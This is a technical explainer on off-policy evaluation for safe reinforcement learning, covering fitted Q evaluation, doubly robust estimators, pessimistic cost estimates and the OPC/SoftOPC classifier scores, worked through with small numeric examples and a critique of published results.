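Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, proposed FQE as a way to check whether a policy stays within its cost limits. Each logged transition consists of a state s, the action a that the behaviour policy took, the cost c, and the next state s′. The evaluator chooses a type of regression model, such as a neural network, and starts from an arbitrary cost Q-function Q₀. Round k then has two parts:

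1. For every transition, compute the target y = c + γ × Qₖ₋₁(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the action that the target policy would take in the next state.
2. Fit a new function Qₖ to these targets by choosing the function f in the model class with the smallest average of (f(s, a) − y)² over the log.

After K rounds, the estimate is the average of Q_K(s, π(s)) over the starting states. If the target policy chooses its actions at random, Q(s′, π(s′)) is the average of Q(s′, a) over the policy's possible actions a, weighted by their probabilities. If a transition ends the episode, its regression target is just c.

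The logged action and its cost come from the behaviour policy, but the next action comes from the target policy. An episode can therefore still be useful even if the two policies disagree at every step. The log only has to contain an example, from any episode, of the target policy's action being taken in a similar state.

In the three-step task, with Q₀ = 0 and no discounting, the estimated probability that the target policy fails from each step onwards develops like this:

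| Round | From step 1 | From step 2 | From step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 9.75% | 5% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 9.75% | 5% |

In round 1, fitted Q evaluation learns only the immediate costs, 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one. In round 2, a right action at step 2 leads to step 3, where the expected cost from round 1 is 0.05, so the expected cost from step 2 is 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0975. The same calculation for step 1 in round 3 gives 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.0975 ≈ 0.143, which is the true violation rate.

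FQE gives exactly the same answer on the lucky log with 75 successes, where ordinary importance sampling gave a misleading estimate. Each action in this task always has the same result, so the log only has to include each action once at each step, and how often the behaviour policy succeeded doesn't affect the answer.

The number of rounds matters because each round carries information about later costs back by only one step. Starting from Q₀ = 0 and stopping too early therefore makes a policy look safer than it is. In the fifty-step task, the target policy fails in 92.3% of episodes, but stopping after ten rounds would give an estimate of 40%.

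### Evaluating a policy and searching for one

FQE is a small change to an older training algorithm, fitted Q iteration, which looks for the best policy. When Q measures cost, fitted Q iteration uses the target y = c + γ × minₐ Qₖ₋₁(s′, a), which assumes that the next action will be the one with the lowest estimated cost. FQE replaces that minimum with the Q-value of the action the target policy would take. In the three-step task, fitted Q iteration would find an expected cost of 0 because the best policy never makes a mistake. That estimate doesn't apply to a policy that makes a mistake 5% of the time.

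For the same reason, an evaluator can't take the expected cost from a Q-function left over from training. That function may describe the algorithm's estimate of the best policy, or an earlier version of the policy, and it may combine harm with other objectives. Le and colleagues faced the last problem because they wanted to minimise a main cost, such as slow driving, while keeping other costs below fixed limits. Their algorithm trains a policy on the sum c + λg, where c is the main cost, g is the constrained cost and λ is the weight of the penalty on g. If the policy exceeds the limit on g, the algorithm raises λ and trains again. The Q-function from training estimates the sum, so they run FQE separately on c and on g to check whether the policy is within its limit. Distribution shift prevents them from checking the constraint by passing the training data through the finished policy, as a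 designer could with an ordinary classifier.

They tested the algorithm on two simulated tasks. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid with holes in it. The log had 5,000 trajectories, and the limit on the probability of falling into a hole was 0.1, about 75% of the behaviour policy's rate. When run, the learned policies always met this limit and came close to the best achievable success rate. The difficulty of this test depends on the log, and the paper describes the behaviour policy in two ways. In the main text, it follows the shortest path with some random actions added, while in the appendix it acts at random 95% of the time, which would give much better coverage.

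CarRacing is harder because the state is a 96 × 96 colour image. The log had about 1,500 trajectories and 94,000 transitions. Two constraints limited how often the car braked and how far it strayed from the centre of the lane. Early versions of the policy broke the braking limit, but the final one met both limits.

Le and colleagues also compared FQE with other estimators on one policy in each task. They drew 30 random subsets at each sample size, from 10% to 100% of the transitions. In FrozenLake, FQE was about as accurate as two doubly robust estimators, which combine importance weights with a learned model. In CarRacing, it was much more accurate than all the other estimators. Per-decision importance sampling typically produced an estimate of 0 there, because the target policy was deterministic and episodes lasted up to 469 steps.

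FQE's win over the doubly robust estimators in CarRacing is limited evidence in its favor. Those estimators used a learned simulator of the race track, which Le and colleagues found could not predict the image several steps ahead. A doubly robust estimator can use FQE in place of the simulator, as they note, but they didn't test that combination. Braking and straying from the lane are also common, so the log had plenty of examples to learn from. A log would probably have few examples, if any, of a rare event such as a fatal crash.

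### Step 40

In the fifty-step task, the quality of the estimate depends on how the regression shares information between steps. The behaviour policy reaches step 40 in 0.017% of episodes, while the target policy would reach it in 13.5%. A log of 10,000 episodes has 1.7 visits to step 40 on average, and 19% of such logs have none.

Suppose the evaluator keeps a separate value for each action at each step. From step 36 on, the log contains on average less than one wrong action per step. If the log has examples of both actions up to step 35, and the values for later steps stay at their initial 0, the evaluator treats the missing data as an absence of harm and estimates a violation rate of 83.4% instead of 92.3%.

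The evaluator could instead leave the step number out of the state, so that all fifty steps share one value for right actions and one for wrong actions. Fifty rounds of FQE then give the correct answer, 92.3%, from a log of 10,000 episodes, far fewer than importance sampling would need. FQE can do this because it assumes, correctly in this task, that step 40 works like the steps the log covers.

Now suppose the two actions swap effects at step 40, so that the action that is right at every other step causes the failure there. A more careful target policy that chooses this action 99.9% of the time fails before step 40 in 4% of episodes and almost always fails at step 40 in the rest, so its true violation rate is 99.9%. FQE with shared values would estimate 4.9%.

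One logged accident at step 40 would raise the estimate only from 4.9% to 5.0%, because the regression would average it with about 40,000 usual actions that did no harm. A model that includes the step number could learn the exception, but only from one or two examples, and a model that flexible would also learn from accidents that were just bad luck.

Le and colleagues describe a similar task called the combination lock. One action moves the agent forward along a chain of states, and the other sends it back to the start. Only the last state has a reward. If the behaviour policy has at least some fixed chance of going back at every state, the number of trajectories needed to evaluate a policy that always moves forward grows exponentially with the length of the chain. So FQE is still subject to the curse of horizon when the behaviour policy almost never reaches the important states.

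### Conditions for an accurate estimate

The theory of FQE has three main conditions: one on the log and two on the regression model.

**Coverage.** Le and colleagues measure how well the log covers the relevant states and actions with a concentration coefficient β, also called concentrability. To define it, they divide the probability that a policy is at a given state-action pair at a given time by that pair's share of the log. They take the largest value of this ratio over all pairs and all sequences of policies, then average over time. For a policy that always takes the right action, the ratio is at most 4.8 in the three-step log, but about 38,000 at step 40 of the fifty-step task. If no policy could visit any state more than 10 times as often as the log does, and the behaviour policy takes every action more than 5% of the time, then β is at most 200.

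The model class must contain the target policy's true cost Q-function, a condition called realisability. If harm depends on the weather and the model has no weather input, no amount of data will make the estimate right in every state.

**Bellman completeness** requires that the model can also fit the targets that arise in each round. Formally, for every function f in the class, the class must contain the function that equals the immediate cost plus γ times the expected value of f at the target policy's next action. This is much stronger than realisability because it applies to every intermediate estimate, not only the final answer.

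A simplified version of a textbook example by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy shows why completeness matters. Two states, A and B, both lead to B, and no step has a cost, so the true expected cost is 0. The model has one parameter θ and predicts a cost of θ in A and 2θ in B. Its predictions are correct when θ = 0, and the log contains both states equally often.

Let γ = 0.99 and start from θ = 1. Both states lead to B, where the predicted cost is 2, so both targets are 1.98. The model can't predict 1.98 in both states, and the best compromise is θ = 1.188. Each further round multiplies θ by 1.188. After 50 rounds, the estimated cost in state A is about 5,500, although the policy never does any harm. If θ starts at −1, the estimate is about −5,500. The estimates get further from the right answer each round, even though the log is good and the model can represent that answer.

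Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) proved in *What Are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that, in general, no algorithm can manage with realisability alone. They assumed that the value function of every policy is a weighted sum of known features, and that the log covers all the directions in which those features vary. Even then, on some tasks any method needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the horizon to estimate a policy's value. An evaluator therefore needs further assumptions, such as completeness or a stronger kind of coverage.

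When the coverage condition holds, Le and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error of FQE is at most

√γ / (1 − γ)^1.5 × [√β × (2d + ε) + 2γ^(K/2) × C̄ / √(1 − γ)]

Here d measures how far the model class is from being complete, ε is the regression error from a finite log, and C̄ is the largest possible total cost. The last term is the error from stopping after K rounds. More data reduces ε and more rounds reduce the last term, but neither reduces d.

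This bound shows what the error depends on, but it's far too loose to certify a policy. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front is about 995. Suppose C̄ is 1 and conditions are otherwise ideal, with β at its lowest possible value of 1, a complete model class and unlimited rounds. Under the paper's sample-size formula, guaranteeing an error below five percentage points would still require more than two trillion logged transitions, and the formula's logarithmic factors raise that further.

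The evaluator also can't check all the conditions, because d is generally impossible to estimate from data, as Le and colleagues note. They suggest that a sufficiently rich model class will usually make d small, which is a reasonable rule of thumb. But every function added to the class also creates new targets that the class has to fit, so a bigger class isn't guaranteed to be closer to complete.

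### Combining the estimate with importance weights

FQE has low variance but can be badly biased, while importance sampling has low bias but high variance. The doubly robust estimator combines them by using importance weights to correct a learned Q-function. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) extended this estimator from single decisions to sequences.

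For a single decision, let Q̂ be the learned cost function and V̂(s) its average over the target policy's actions in state s. The Q-function alone would give the estimate V̂(s). The log also shows what actually happened after action a, so c − Q̂(s, a) is the Q-function's error on that decision. The estimator weights this error by the importance ratio ρ = π(a | s) / π_b(a | s) and adds it:

D = V̂(s) + ρ × [c − Q̂(s, a)]

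For a sequence, the cost after action aₜ includes everything that comes later, so the estimator works backwards from the last step, with D equal to 0 after the end of the episode:

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ × [cₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

The final estimate is the average of D₁ over the logged episodes.

If the ratios are right, ρ × Q̂(s, a) averages to V̂(s) over the behaviour policy's actions. The two terms then cancel on average, leaving an importance-sampling estimate that is unbiased for any Q̂. If Q̂ is right, the term in square brackets averages 0 after every action, so wrong ratios add no bias. Working backwards from the last step extends both arguments to the whole episode. If the ratios and Q̂ are both wrong, the bias for a single decision is the average over the behaviour policy's actions of (error in the ratio) × (error in Q̂), up to sign.

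The table shows how this works in the missing-hazard example, where the fatal action's correct weight is 50 and the true violation rate is 50%. It gives the average estimate over many logs, assuming the Q-function's value for the harmless action is correct.

| Q̂ for the fatal action | Weight | Q-function alone | Importance sampling alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 50 (right) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
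| 0.2 | 50 (right) | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 (right) | 25 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 25 | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 167 | 10% | 167% | 143% |

In the fourth row, both parts are wrong, but combining them gives a better estimate than either alone. In the last row, the evaluator thinks the behaviour policy took the fatal action 0.3% of the time instead of 1%, and the correction makes the estimate worse. In this example, that happens whenever the weight is more than double its correct value.

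A log without the fatal action is still misleading. In the second row, the doubly robust estimate from such a log is 10%, because there is no recorded error to correct.

The doubly robust estimator does somewhat better with the swapped actions at step 40. If the log has one episode that took the usual action there and failed, that episode's weight is about 7,200, and the estimated violation rate rises from 5% to about 77%. The same accident barely affected the FQE estimate with shared values. An estimate that depends this heavily on one episode is imprecise, but it would at least lead an evaluator to examine that episode. About 26% of logs contain no such episode, and for those the doubly robust estimate is also 4.9%.

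### Why underestimated costs are the dangerous ones

An error in an estimated reward often does no harm. If every action's estimate is 10 points too high, the best action still ranks highest. But the absolute size of the cost matters because it has to stay below a fixed limit. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* and conclude that underestimating the cost is the error to avoid. An overestimate may lead an operator to reject a good policy, but an underestimate may lead them to approve an unsafe one.

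Training tends to underestimate future cost, even when the estimation errors initially average 0. The algorithm picks the action with the lowest estimated cost, which is often one whose error is negative. In symbols, E[min Q̂] ≤ min E[Q̂]. Guo and colleagues add that bootstrapping, which uses one estimate as the target for another, can make this bias accumulate from step to step.

The same thing happens when an operator chooses among finished policies. Suppose ten policies all have a true violation rate of 12%, the limit is 10%, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of two percentage points. A single policy's estimate would fall below the limit by luck 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one of the ten does is 82%. The lowest of the ten estimates averages 8.9%. A training algorithm may in effect compare thousands of candidates.

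FQE doesn't take a minimum, so it doesn't add this bias when the target policy was chosen without using the log. If the policy was trained on the same log, though, it may favour actions that look harmless there by chance, and FQE will repeat the mistake. Evaluating on a separate part of the log removes errors due to chance in the training part, but it can't reveal a hazard that is missing from both parts.

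Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, measured the bias by comparing the estimated costs with the actual costs of running the policies. In robot navigation tasks where costs were rare, the estimates were too low early in training, and the policies exceeded their cost limits over the same period. They conclude that when costs are sparse, this bias is a bigger obstacle than the way the algorithm explores. Their algorithm collects new data as it learns, which can eventually correct the estimate for an action that was more harmful than it seemed, but with a fixed log the error would remain.

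One remedy is to make the cost estimate pessimistic. Guo and colleagues train several cost Q-functions and use their mean plus k times their standard deviation, so disagreement between them raises the estimate. They also add a term to the training objective that pushes up the estimated costs of the policy's actions. Their policies stayed within the cost limit on all four simulated running tasks, with costs between 0% and 89% of the limit. None of the six methods they compared it with did so on all four. The tests varied the cost limit and another setting but not k, so they don't show how much the pessimistic estimate contributed to the success.

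Li and colleagues have each Q-function predict a range of possible future costs instead of one average. They pool the predictions and discard the lowest ones. They found that discarding too many could hinder learning when costs and rewards were rare, so in the navigation tasks they kept all the predictions and averaged over the high-cost end. They also describe MICE, a method that stores unsafe states and adds an extra cost near them.

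Pessimism based on disagreement only works if the Q-functions disagree where the log has little data. Li and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that its Q-functions learn from such similar signals that they may also agree about unfamiliar situations. Suppose five Q-functions estimate violation rates of 4%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 6% for the policy that fails at step 40. With k = 2, the pessimistic estimate is 6.3%, but the true rate is 99.9%. All five rely on the same assumption about step 40, so their agreement isn't evidence that it's correct.

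### Training without off-policy evaluation

Some researchers have responded to these problems by removing off-policy evaluation from training. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) argue that running off-policy evaluation four times per round, as Le and colleagues' algorithm does, is slow and can make estimation errors compound exponentially over successive rounds.

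The point about speed is clearly fair, but the claim about exponential growth is harder to assess. In Le and colleagues' proof, FQE's error is multiplied in the final guarantee by a constant that doesn't grow with the number of rounds, because each round evaluates its policy afresh from the log. The proof assumes good coverage and a complete model class, and the errors could be worse without them. Chemingui and colleagues' experiments don't settle the question, because the eight methods they tested against didn't include Le and colleagues' algorithm.

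The O3SRL algorithm chooses the penalty λ from a short list, usually of five values between 0 and 5. It treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem: it tries a penalty, trains briefly, and adjusts how often it will use that penalty again. This avoids a separate evaluation of the cost in each round, but the adjustment still uses a rough estimate of the current policy's reward minus penalty. The theory assumes that this estimate is right on average.

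When Chemingui and colleagues ran the resulting policies on eight simulated control tasks with a strict cost limit, O3SRL was the only method whose average cost was within the limit on all eight. It also met the limit on six of seven further tasks. These are good results, but they are averages, and at least one of the individual policies was unsafe. On a task called DroneRun, the average cost over three training runs was 0.68 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Three non-negative numbers can only have that mean and standard deviation if two are close to 0 and the third is about 2, so one of the three policies had about twice the allowed cost.

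The researchers could see this because they ran the policies in a simulator. They also found that lowering the largest penalty on the list from 5 to 2 raised the average cost on another drone task from 0.23 to 13 times the limit. An operator who can't try the policy out would have to find such failures from the log, and so would again need off-policy evaluation at the end of training.

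## Scoring logged state-action pairs with a classifier

An operator who has fifteen trained robots and time to try only three can choose among them using a score that is usually higher for the better robots, without knowing each one's success rate. Irpan and colleagues designed such a score in 2019 for robots that pick objects out of a bin using camera images. It measures how well a policy's own Q-function separates logged actions that left success possible from those that ruled it out. They could not use importance sampling because their policies were deterministic and they assumed no knowledge of the behaviour policy. They also expected a learned model of the camera images to be too inaccurate.

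Their method, off-policy classification (OPC), applies to policies that choose the action with the highest Q-value, in tasks where every episode ends in success (a return of 1) or failure (a return of 0). As before, a state-action pair is feasible if an optimal policy could still succeed after it, and catastrophic if no policy could. A state is feasible if it has at least one feasible action, and catastrophic otherwise.

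### A bound on the success rate

A policy that rarely takes catastrophic actions should usually succeed, unless it is unlucky. The theorem behind OPC makes this precise:

R(π) ≥ 1 − T(ε + c)

R(π) is the policy's success rate and T is the number of steps. Let εₜ be the probability that the policy takes a catastrophic action at step t, given that all its earlier actions were feasible and it is still in a feasible state. Then ε is the average of εₜ over the T steps. The term c is the largest probability, over all feasible state-action pairs, that the environment moves to a catastrophic state by chance.

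To prove the bound, suppose the episode starts in a feasible state. If it fails, there must be a step at which success first became impossible. Either the policy took a catastrophic action at that step, or it took a feasible one and had bad luck. Once the policy has reached step t in a feasible state, the probability of one or the other is at most εₜ + c. Adding up the steps gives

1 − R(π) ≤ Σₜ P(still in a feasible state at step t) × (εₜ + c) ≤ Σₜ (εₜ + c) = T(ε + c).

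The second inequality holds because no probability is greater than 1.

In the three-step task, the state and action fully determine the outcome, so c = 0. The target policy has a 5% chance of taking a wrong action at each step, so its true failure rate is 0.05 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.9025) = 14.3%. The bound replaces 0.95 and 0.9025 with 1, which gives 15%. The guaranteed success rate is therefore 85%, close to the true 85.7%.

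Over 50 steps, the lower bound on the same policy's success rate is 1 − 50 × 0.05 = −150%. With a 5% error rate, the bound is useless from 20 steps on, where it falls to zero or below. To guarantee 90% success over 50 steps, ε would have to be at most 0.2%. An evaluator would also need to estimate ε very accurately, because a policy that makes no mistakes for 49 steps and then always takes a catastrophic action has an ε of only 2%.

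Still, the dependence on T is milder than in some related results. Irpan and colleagues give a second proof, for deterministic tasks, that starts from an imitation learning theorem by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell. In that theorem the loss can grow with T², because a policy that strays from the expert's path may incur a loss at every later step, whereas a failed episode here loses only its single reward.

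The bad-luck term can make the bound very pessimistic. Suppose a 50-step drive includes one junction where the best driver has a 1% chance of an unavoidable crash, and no other step involves chance. A driver who makes no mistakes succeeds 99% of the time. But c is 0.01, and the bound subtracts c once for each of the 50 steps, so it guarantees a success rate of only 50%.

### Labels that only successes provide

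To use the theorem, an evaluator has to estimate ε, which requires knowing which actions were catastrophic. Every state-action pair in a successful episode must have been feasible, because a catastrophic action would have made success impossible. This is true however bad the behaviour policy was.

A failed episode may contain one catastrophic action, several, or none if the failure was bad luck, and the recorded outcome doesn't show which. For example, a robot that drops a cup at step 18 may have gripped it badly at step 6, and its actions in between may have been fine.

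In the three-step log, the 64 successes provide 192 pairs labelled feasible. The 61 failures contain 113 pairs, 52 with right actions and 61 with wrong ones. We can tell these apart because we know the rules of the task, but OPC treats all 113 as unlabelled.

*Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar asymmetry. When a robot runs out of time, the record doesn't show whether it was failing or only slow. The method starts with states that preceded an observed success, whose values it can calculate with confidence, and extends those values to similar states in the timed-out episodes. It evaluates a policy on that policy's own episodes, so it isn't off-policy evaluation. But the same idea could add labels to an OPC log, where a state from a failed episode may closely resemble one from which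 another episode succeeded.

### Measuring false positives without negative examples

Learning from some positive examples and many unlabelled ones is called positive-unlabeled (PU) learning. It works if the evaluator knows the class prior p(y=1), the share of all pairs that are positive. Here y = 1 means feasible and y = 0 means catastrophic. For any function f of a state-action pair, the average over all pairs combines the averages over the two classes:

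E[f] = p(y=1) × E[f | y=1] + p(y=0) × E[f | y=0]

Now let f be 1 if a classifier predicts that the pair is feasible, and 0 if it predicts that the pair is catastrophic. The last term is then the share of all pairs that are catastrophic but that the classifier accepts as feasible. This is the false-positive risk, and rearranging the equation gives

p(y=0) × E[f | y=0] = E[f] − p(y=1) × E[f | y=1].

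Positive and unlabelled examples are enough to estimate every term on the right-hand side. Irpan and colleagues need to measure only false positives, where the classifier accepts an action that makes success impossible. If the classifier rejects a feasible action, the policy may miss an opportunity, but it can still succeed.

We can check the identity on the three-step log. Of its 305 pairs, 244 are right actions, so the true class prior is 0.8. Suppose the classifier accepts all the right actions and also the 25 wrong ones at step 1. It then accepts 269/305 = 88.2% of all pairs and 100% of the feasible ones. The formula gives 0.882 − 0.8 = 0.082, which matches the share of pairs that are wrong actions the classifier accepted, 25/305.

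The identity is exact, but the evaluator has to estimate E[f | y=1] from the labelled pairs, which may not be typical of all feasible pairs. The three-step log has 64 labelled pairs at each step, but 100 right actions at step 1, 80 at step 2 and 64 at step 3. Suppose the classifier accepts all the right actions at steps 2 and 3 and nothing else. It makes no false positives, but the formula gives 144/305 − 0.8 × 128/192 = −0.06, an impossible negative share.

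### OPC and SoftOPC

OPC uses the Q-function as the classifier. It accepts a pair as feasible if Q(s, a) is above a threshold b. The score is the false-positive risk with its sign reversed, so that higher is better:

OPC(Q) = p(y=1) × [share of labelled pairs with Q > b] − [share of all pairs with Q > b]

Irpan and colleagues set p(y=1) to 1 in their main experiments, reasoning that ε refers to states that a perfect expert would reach and that an expert takes only feasible actions. The score is then the difference between the two shares. They choose b separately for each Q-function to maximize its score, so overestimating every pair by the same amount does not lower a Q-function's score.

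An evaluator can find the best threshold in one pass through the pairs, sorted from highest to lowest Q-value. Let N be the number of pairs in the log and N₊ the number with labels. Each unlabelled pair gets the value −1/N, and each labelled pair gets p(y=1)/N₊ − 1/N. The score at a threshold b is the sum of these values over all pairs with a Q-value above b. The evaluator keeps a running total of the values, adding those for pairs with equal Q-values in a single step, and takes the largest total.

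In the three-step log with p(y=1) = 1, accepting a labelled pair adds about 0.0019 to the score, and accepting an unlabelled pair subtracts about 0.0033. A Q-function that ranks every right action above every wrong one scores 1 − 244/305 = 0.2, the highest possible score on this log. A Q-function with the reverse ranking scores 0, because it can do no better than accepting every pair (1 − 1 = 0) or none.

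The score of 0.2 can't be interpreted as an error rate, because it corresponds to a false-positive risk of −20%, and putting that into the theorem gives a success rate of at least 160%. An evaluator can use OPC scores to compare Q-functions on the same log, but can't use them in the bound that motivated them.

The score also differs from ε because the theorem concerns the states that the target policy reaches while it can still succeed, but the log contains the behaviour policy's states. Irpan and colleagues considered using only the transitions where the logged action matches the target policy's choice, but there may be too few of these. They instead assume that errors on the log correlate with errors in the target policy's own states. They admit that this is a strong assumption and rely on experiments to support it.

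SoftOPC drops the threshold and uses the Q-values themselves:

SoftOPC(Q) = p(y=1) × [mean Q over labelled pairs] − [mean Q over all pairs]

It averages within each episode first, so that long episodes don't count for more than short ones. If a Q-function gives every right action in the three-step task a value of 1 and every wrong one a value of 0, its SoftOPC score is 0.32. Multiplying all the values by ten raises the SoftOPC score to 3.2 without changing the policy. The OPC score stays at 0.2, because it depends only on the order of the values.

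Irpan and colleagues tested this difference on 1,000 random Q-functions in a toy task. When each Q-function had a different scale, SoftOPC ranked the policies less accurately than before, while OPC ranked them just as well. When all the Q-functions shared one large scale, SoftOPC again ranked them better than OPC. SoftOPC therefore suits Q-functions with a fixed output range, such as the grasping networks, whose outputs always lie between 0 and 1.

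### How a policy that always fails can outscore a perfect one

Irpan and colleagues have a good argument for judging a Q-function by how it ranks actions instead of how accurately it predicts return. If we apply any increasing function to a perfect Q-function's values, the results may be badly wrong as predictions of return, but the best action in each state still ranks highest. A measure of prediction error would penalise the altered Q-function even though it still identifies the best actions.

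But the policy depends only on how the Q-function ranks the actions within each state, whereas OPC compares pairs from different states against a single threshold. The table illustrates the difference with two Q-functions for the three-step task. Each entry gives the value of the right action, then that of the wrong one.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | True success rate | OPC | SoftOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
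| Q-function A | 0.3 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.8 | 100% | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Q-function B | 0.2 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 0.1 | 0.9 / 0.1 | 0% | 0.19 | 0.18 |

A always ranks the right action first, so its policy never fails. B's policy fails every time because B ranks the wrong action first at step 1. B still does better on both scores. No single threshold separates A's right actions from its wrong ones, because A gives the wrong action at step 3 a higher value than the right action at step 2. B separates the actions at steps 2 and 3 very well, and its mistake at step 1 lowers its OPC score by less than 0.01.

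The example is contrived, but averages over logged steps generally have this weakness. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) describes it in another common measure for choosing among saved versions of a robot policy, the average difference between the policy's actions and those in recorded demonstrations. In the paper's illustration, one policy follows the demonstration almost exactly but breaks a cup with a single action, while another strays slightly throughout and completes the task. The policy that breaks the cup has the lower average error.

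Kim and colleagues propose RACE, an alternative that needs no Q-function. RACE compares the policy's action at each recorded step with the demonstrated one, and allows more deviation where the actions in successful recordings vary more across similar states. A deviation within that range scores 1, and a larger one scores less. RACE multiplies the step scores along the trajectory, so one large deviation reduces the credit for everything after it. In eight simulated tasks, they used ten held-out demonstrations to rank twelve saved versions of a policy. The average correlation with actual success was 0.83 for RACE and 0.52 for the ordinary validation loss.

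The multiplication would make sense in a safety score, since good actions later can't offset a fatal one. But RACE learns only from successes, so if the demonstrators often took a dangerous shortcut and still succeeded, RACE would treat the shortcut as normal.

### The experiments of 2019

Irpan and colleagues tested OPC and SoftOPC by training many Q-functions for the same task, running each policy to find its true success rate, and comparing these rates with the scores. They report Spearman's rank correlation and R², the share of the variation in success rates that a straight-line fit to the scores explains.

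The first experiment used a binary tree in which a policy moves left or right at each of six levels and exactly one endpoint is a success. The log had 1,000 episodes of random moves, and the policies came from 1,000 random Q-functions. The second experiment used the video game Pong, with each episode ending after the first point so that it was either won or lost. It scored 175 saved policies on 1,140 episodes from 38 partly trained players.

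The simulated grasping experiments used 452 saved policies trained on 100,000 grasp attempts, which was too few for stable performance, and 391 trained on 900,000. The validation log had 50,000 episodes with the objects from training and 10,000 with new objects.

The real robots used 15 models, whose success rates over 714 attempts each ranged from 17% to 91%. The log contained 4,000 real attempts, 40% of them successful, with objects that were not in the final test.

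| Task | OPC: R², Spearman | SoftOPC: R², Spearman | Sum of advantages: R², Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary tree | 0.21, 0.50 | 0.19, 0.51 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Pong | 0.50, 0.72 | 0.36, 0.75 | 0.09, −0.32 |
| Simulated grasping, training objects | 0.49, 0.86 | 0.55, 0.76 | 0.74, 0.81 |
| Simulated grasping, new objects | 0.35, 0.66 | 0.48, 0.77 | 0.74, 0.78 |
| Real grasping | 0.81, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.94 | 0.12, 0.50 |

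The sum of advantages, in the last column, uses the policy's own Q-values to measure how far the logged actions fall short of the actions the policy prefers. It was the strongest alternative to the classifier scores and had a higher R² than either of them in simulated grasping, but it explained only 12% of the variation on the real robots.

Another competing metric was the temporal-difference error, the usual training loss for Q-functions. In simulated grasping, policies with a lower error tended to perform better, with Spearman correlations of −0.37 and −0.51. On the real robots the correlation was +0.48, so choosing models with a low error, as the simulations suggested, would have tended to select the worse ones.

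SoftOPC's results on the real robots are impressive, especially because seven of the models had trained only in simulation. But Irpan and colleagues compared it with weak baselines. They left out importance sampling and learned models, which they considered infeasible for this task, and they did not test FQE. Eight of the 15 models are also versions of just two models with different amounts of extra training on real grasps, so the 15 are not independent cases. This extra training raised both the score and the success rate. However, SoftOPC's rank correlation with success is still 0.86 among the seven simulation-only models, so its results don't depend entirely on the effect of extra training.

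In the individual results, the SoftOPC score identified a good model but put two weaker ones in the wrong order. The model with the highest score, 0.166, succeeded in 88.3% of its attempts, so an operator choosing by score would have been only 2.4 percentage points below the best model's 90.7%. The model with the lowest score, 0.040, was trained in a simulation with heavily randomised colours and lighting and succeeded 34.9% of the time. A model trained in a plain simulation scored higher, 0.056, but succeeded only 16.7% of the time.

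An operator could try to convert scores into success rates by fitting a line to models that have already run. The best-fitting line through these 15 points typically misses the true rate by about seven percentage points, and for the model from the plain simulation it predicts 32%, almost double the true rate. That is precise enough to shortlist policies, but not to show whether a policy meets a violation limit of 2.5%. The researchers could also fit this line only because they had run all 15 models on real robots.

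### Chance and unusual logs

Both scores did worse when the environment was more random. In one version of the tree, the environment sometimes replaced the policy's action with a random one. SoftOPC's Spearman correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.39 when this happened 40% of the time, and to 0.18 at 60%. In Pong, when the game repeated the previous action 25% of the time regardless of the policy's choice, R² fell from 0.50 to 0.33 for OPC and from 0.36 to 0.16 for SoftOPC. The competing metrics generally did even worse.

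Some decline is unavoidable, since a policy's choices matter less when its actions are often overruled. A more specific problem is that the theorem allows for bad luck through the term c, which neither score estimates. Irpan's (2019) blog post about the method, *Off-Policy Classification*, lists deterministic dynamics as one of the method's two assumptions and leaves noisier tasks to future work.

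The scores were more robust to changes in the log. The real grasping data came from two policies, one with a 28% success rate and one with 51%. When Irpan and colleagues used data from the worse policy alone, SoftOPC's correlation with success was only slightly weaker.

Irpan and colleagues then tried an extreme case in simulation, a log from an almost random policy that succeeded on only 1% of grasps. On new objects, SoftOPC had an R² of 0.83 and a Spearman correlation of 0.94, and OPC had 0.83 and 0.88. These figures are better than those from the ordinary log with new objects. They note that this policy reached a broad range of states, which may have mattered more than the shortage of successes.

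This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train grasping robots, but a safety evaluator usually has the opposite kind of log, with many successes and hardly any failures. When p(y=1) = 1, we can rewrite the OPC score as

OPC = [share of pairs that are unlabelled] × [share of labelled pairs accepted − share of unlabelled pairs accepted].

For the best Q-function in the three-step task, this is 0.37 × (1 − 0.46) = 0.2, as before. Suppose that one episode in 1,000 contains a violation and all episodes are equally long. No Q-function can then score above 0.001. The small factor is the same for every Q-function, so it doesn't by itself change the ranking. But in a log of 50,000 episodes, the ranking depends on the values each Q-function assigns in the 50 episodes with violations, and on which actions happened to occur in them.

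If the log has no violations, every pair has a positive label and every Q-function scores 0. So a policy that slows down at the school crossing and one that doesn't would get the same score on the 50,000 accident-free drives through it.

### From task success to safety

All these experiments measured task success. To turn OPC into a safety score, an evaluator would have to define success as an episode without a violation. A pair is then feasible if some policy could still avoid a violation after it, and the theorem becomes a limit on the violation probability:

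P_π(violation) ≤ T(ε + c)

This extension isn't in the paper, but the proof applies to it without changes. Every state-action pair in an episode without a violation is labeled feasible, as long as the log records violations reliably.

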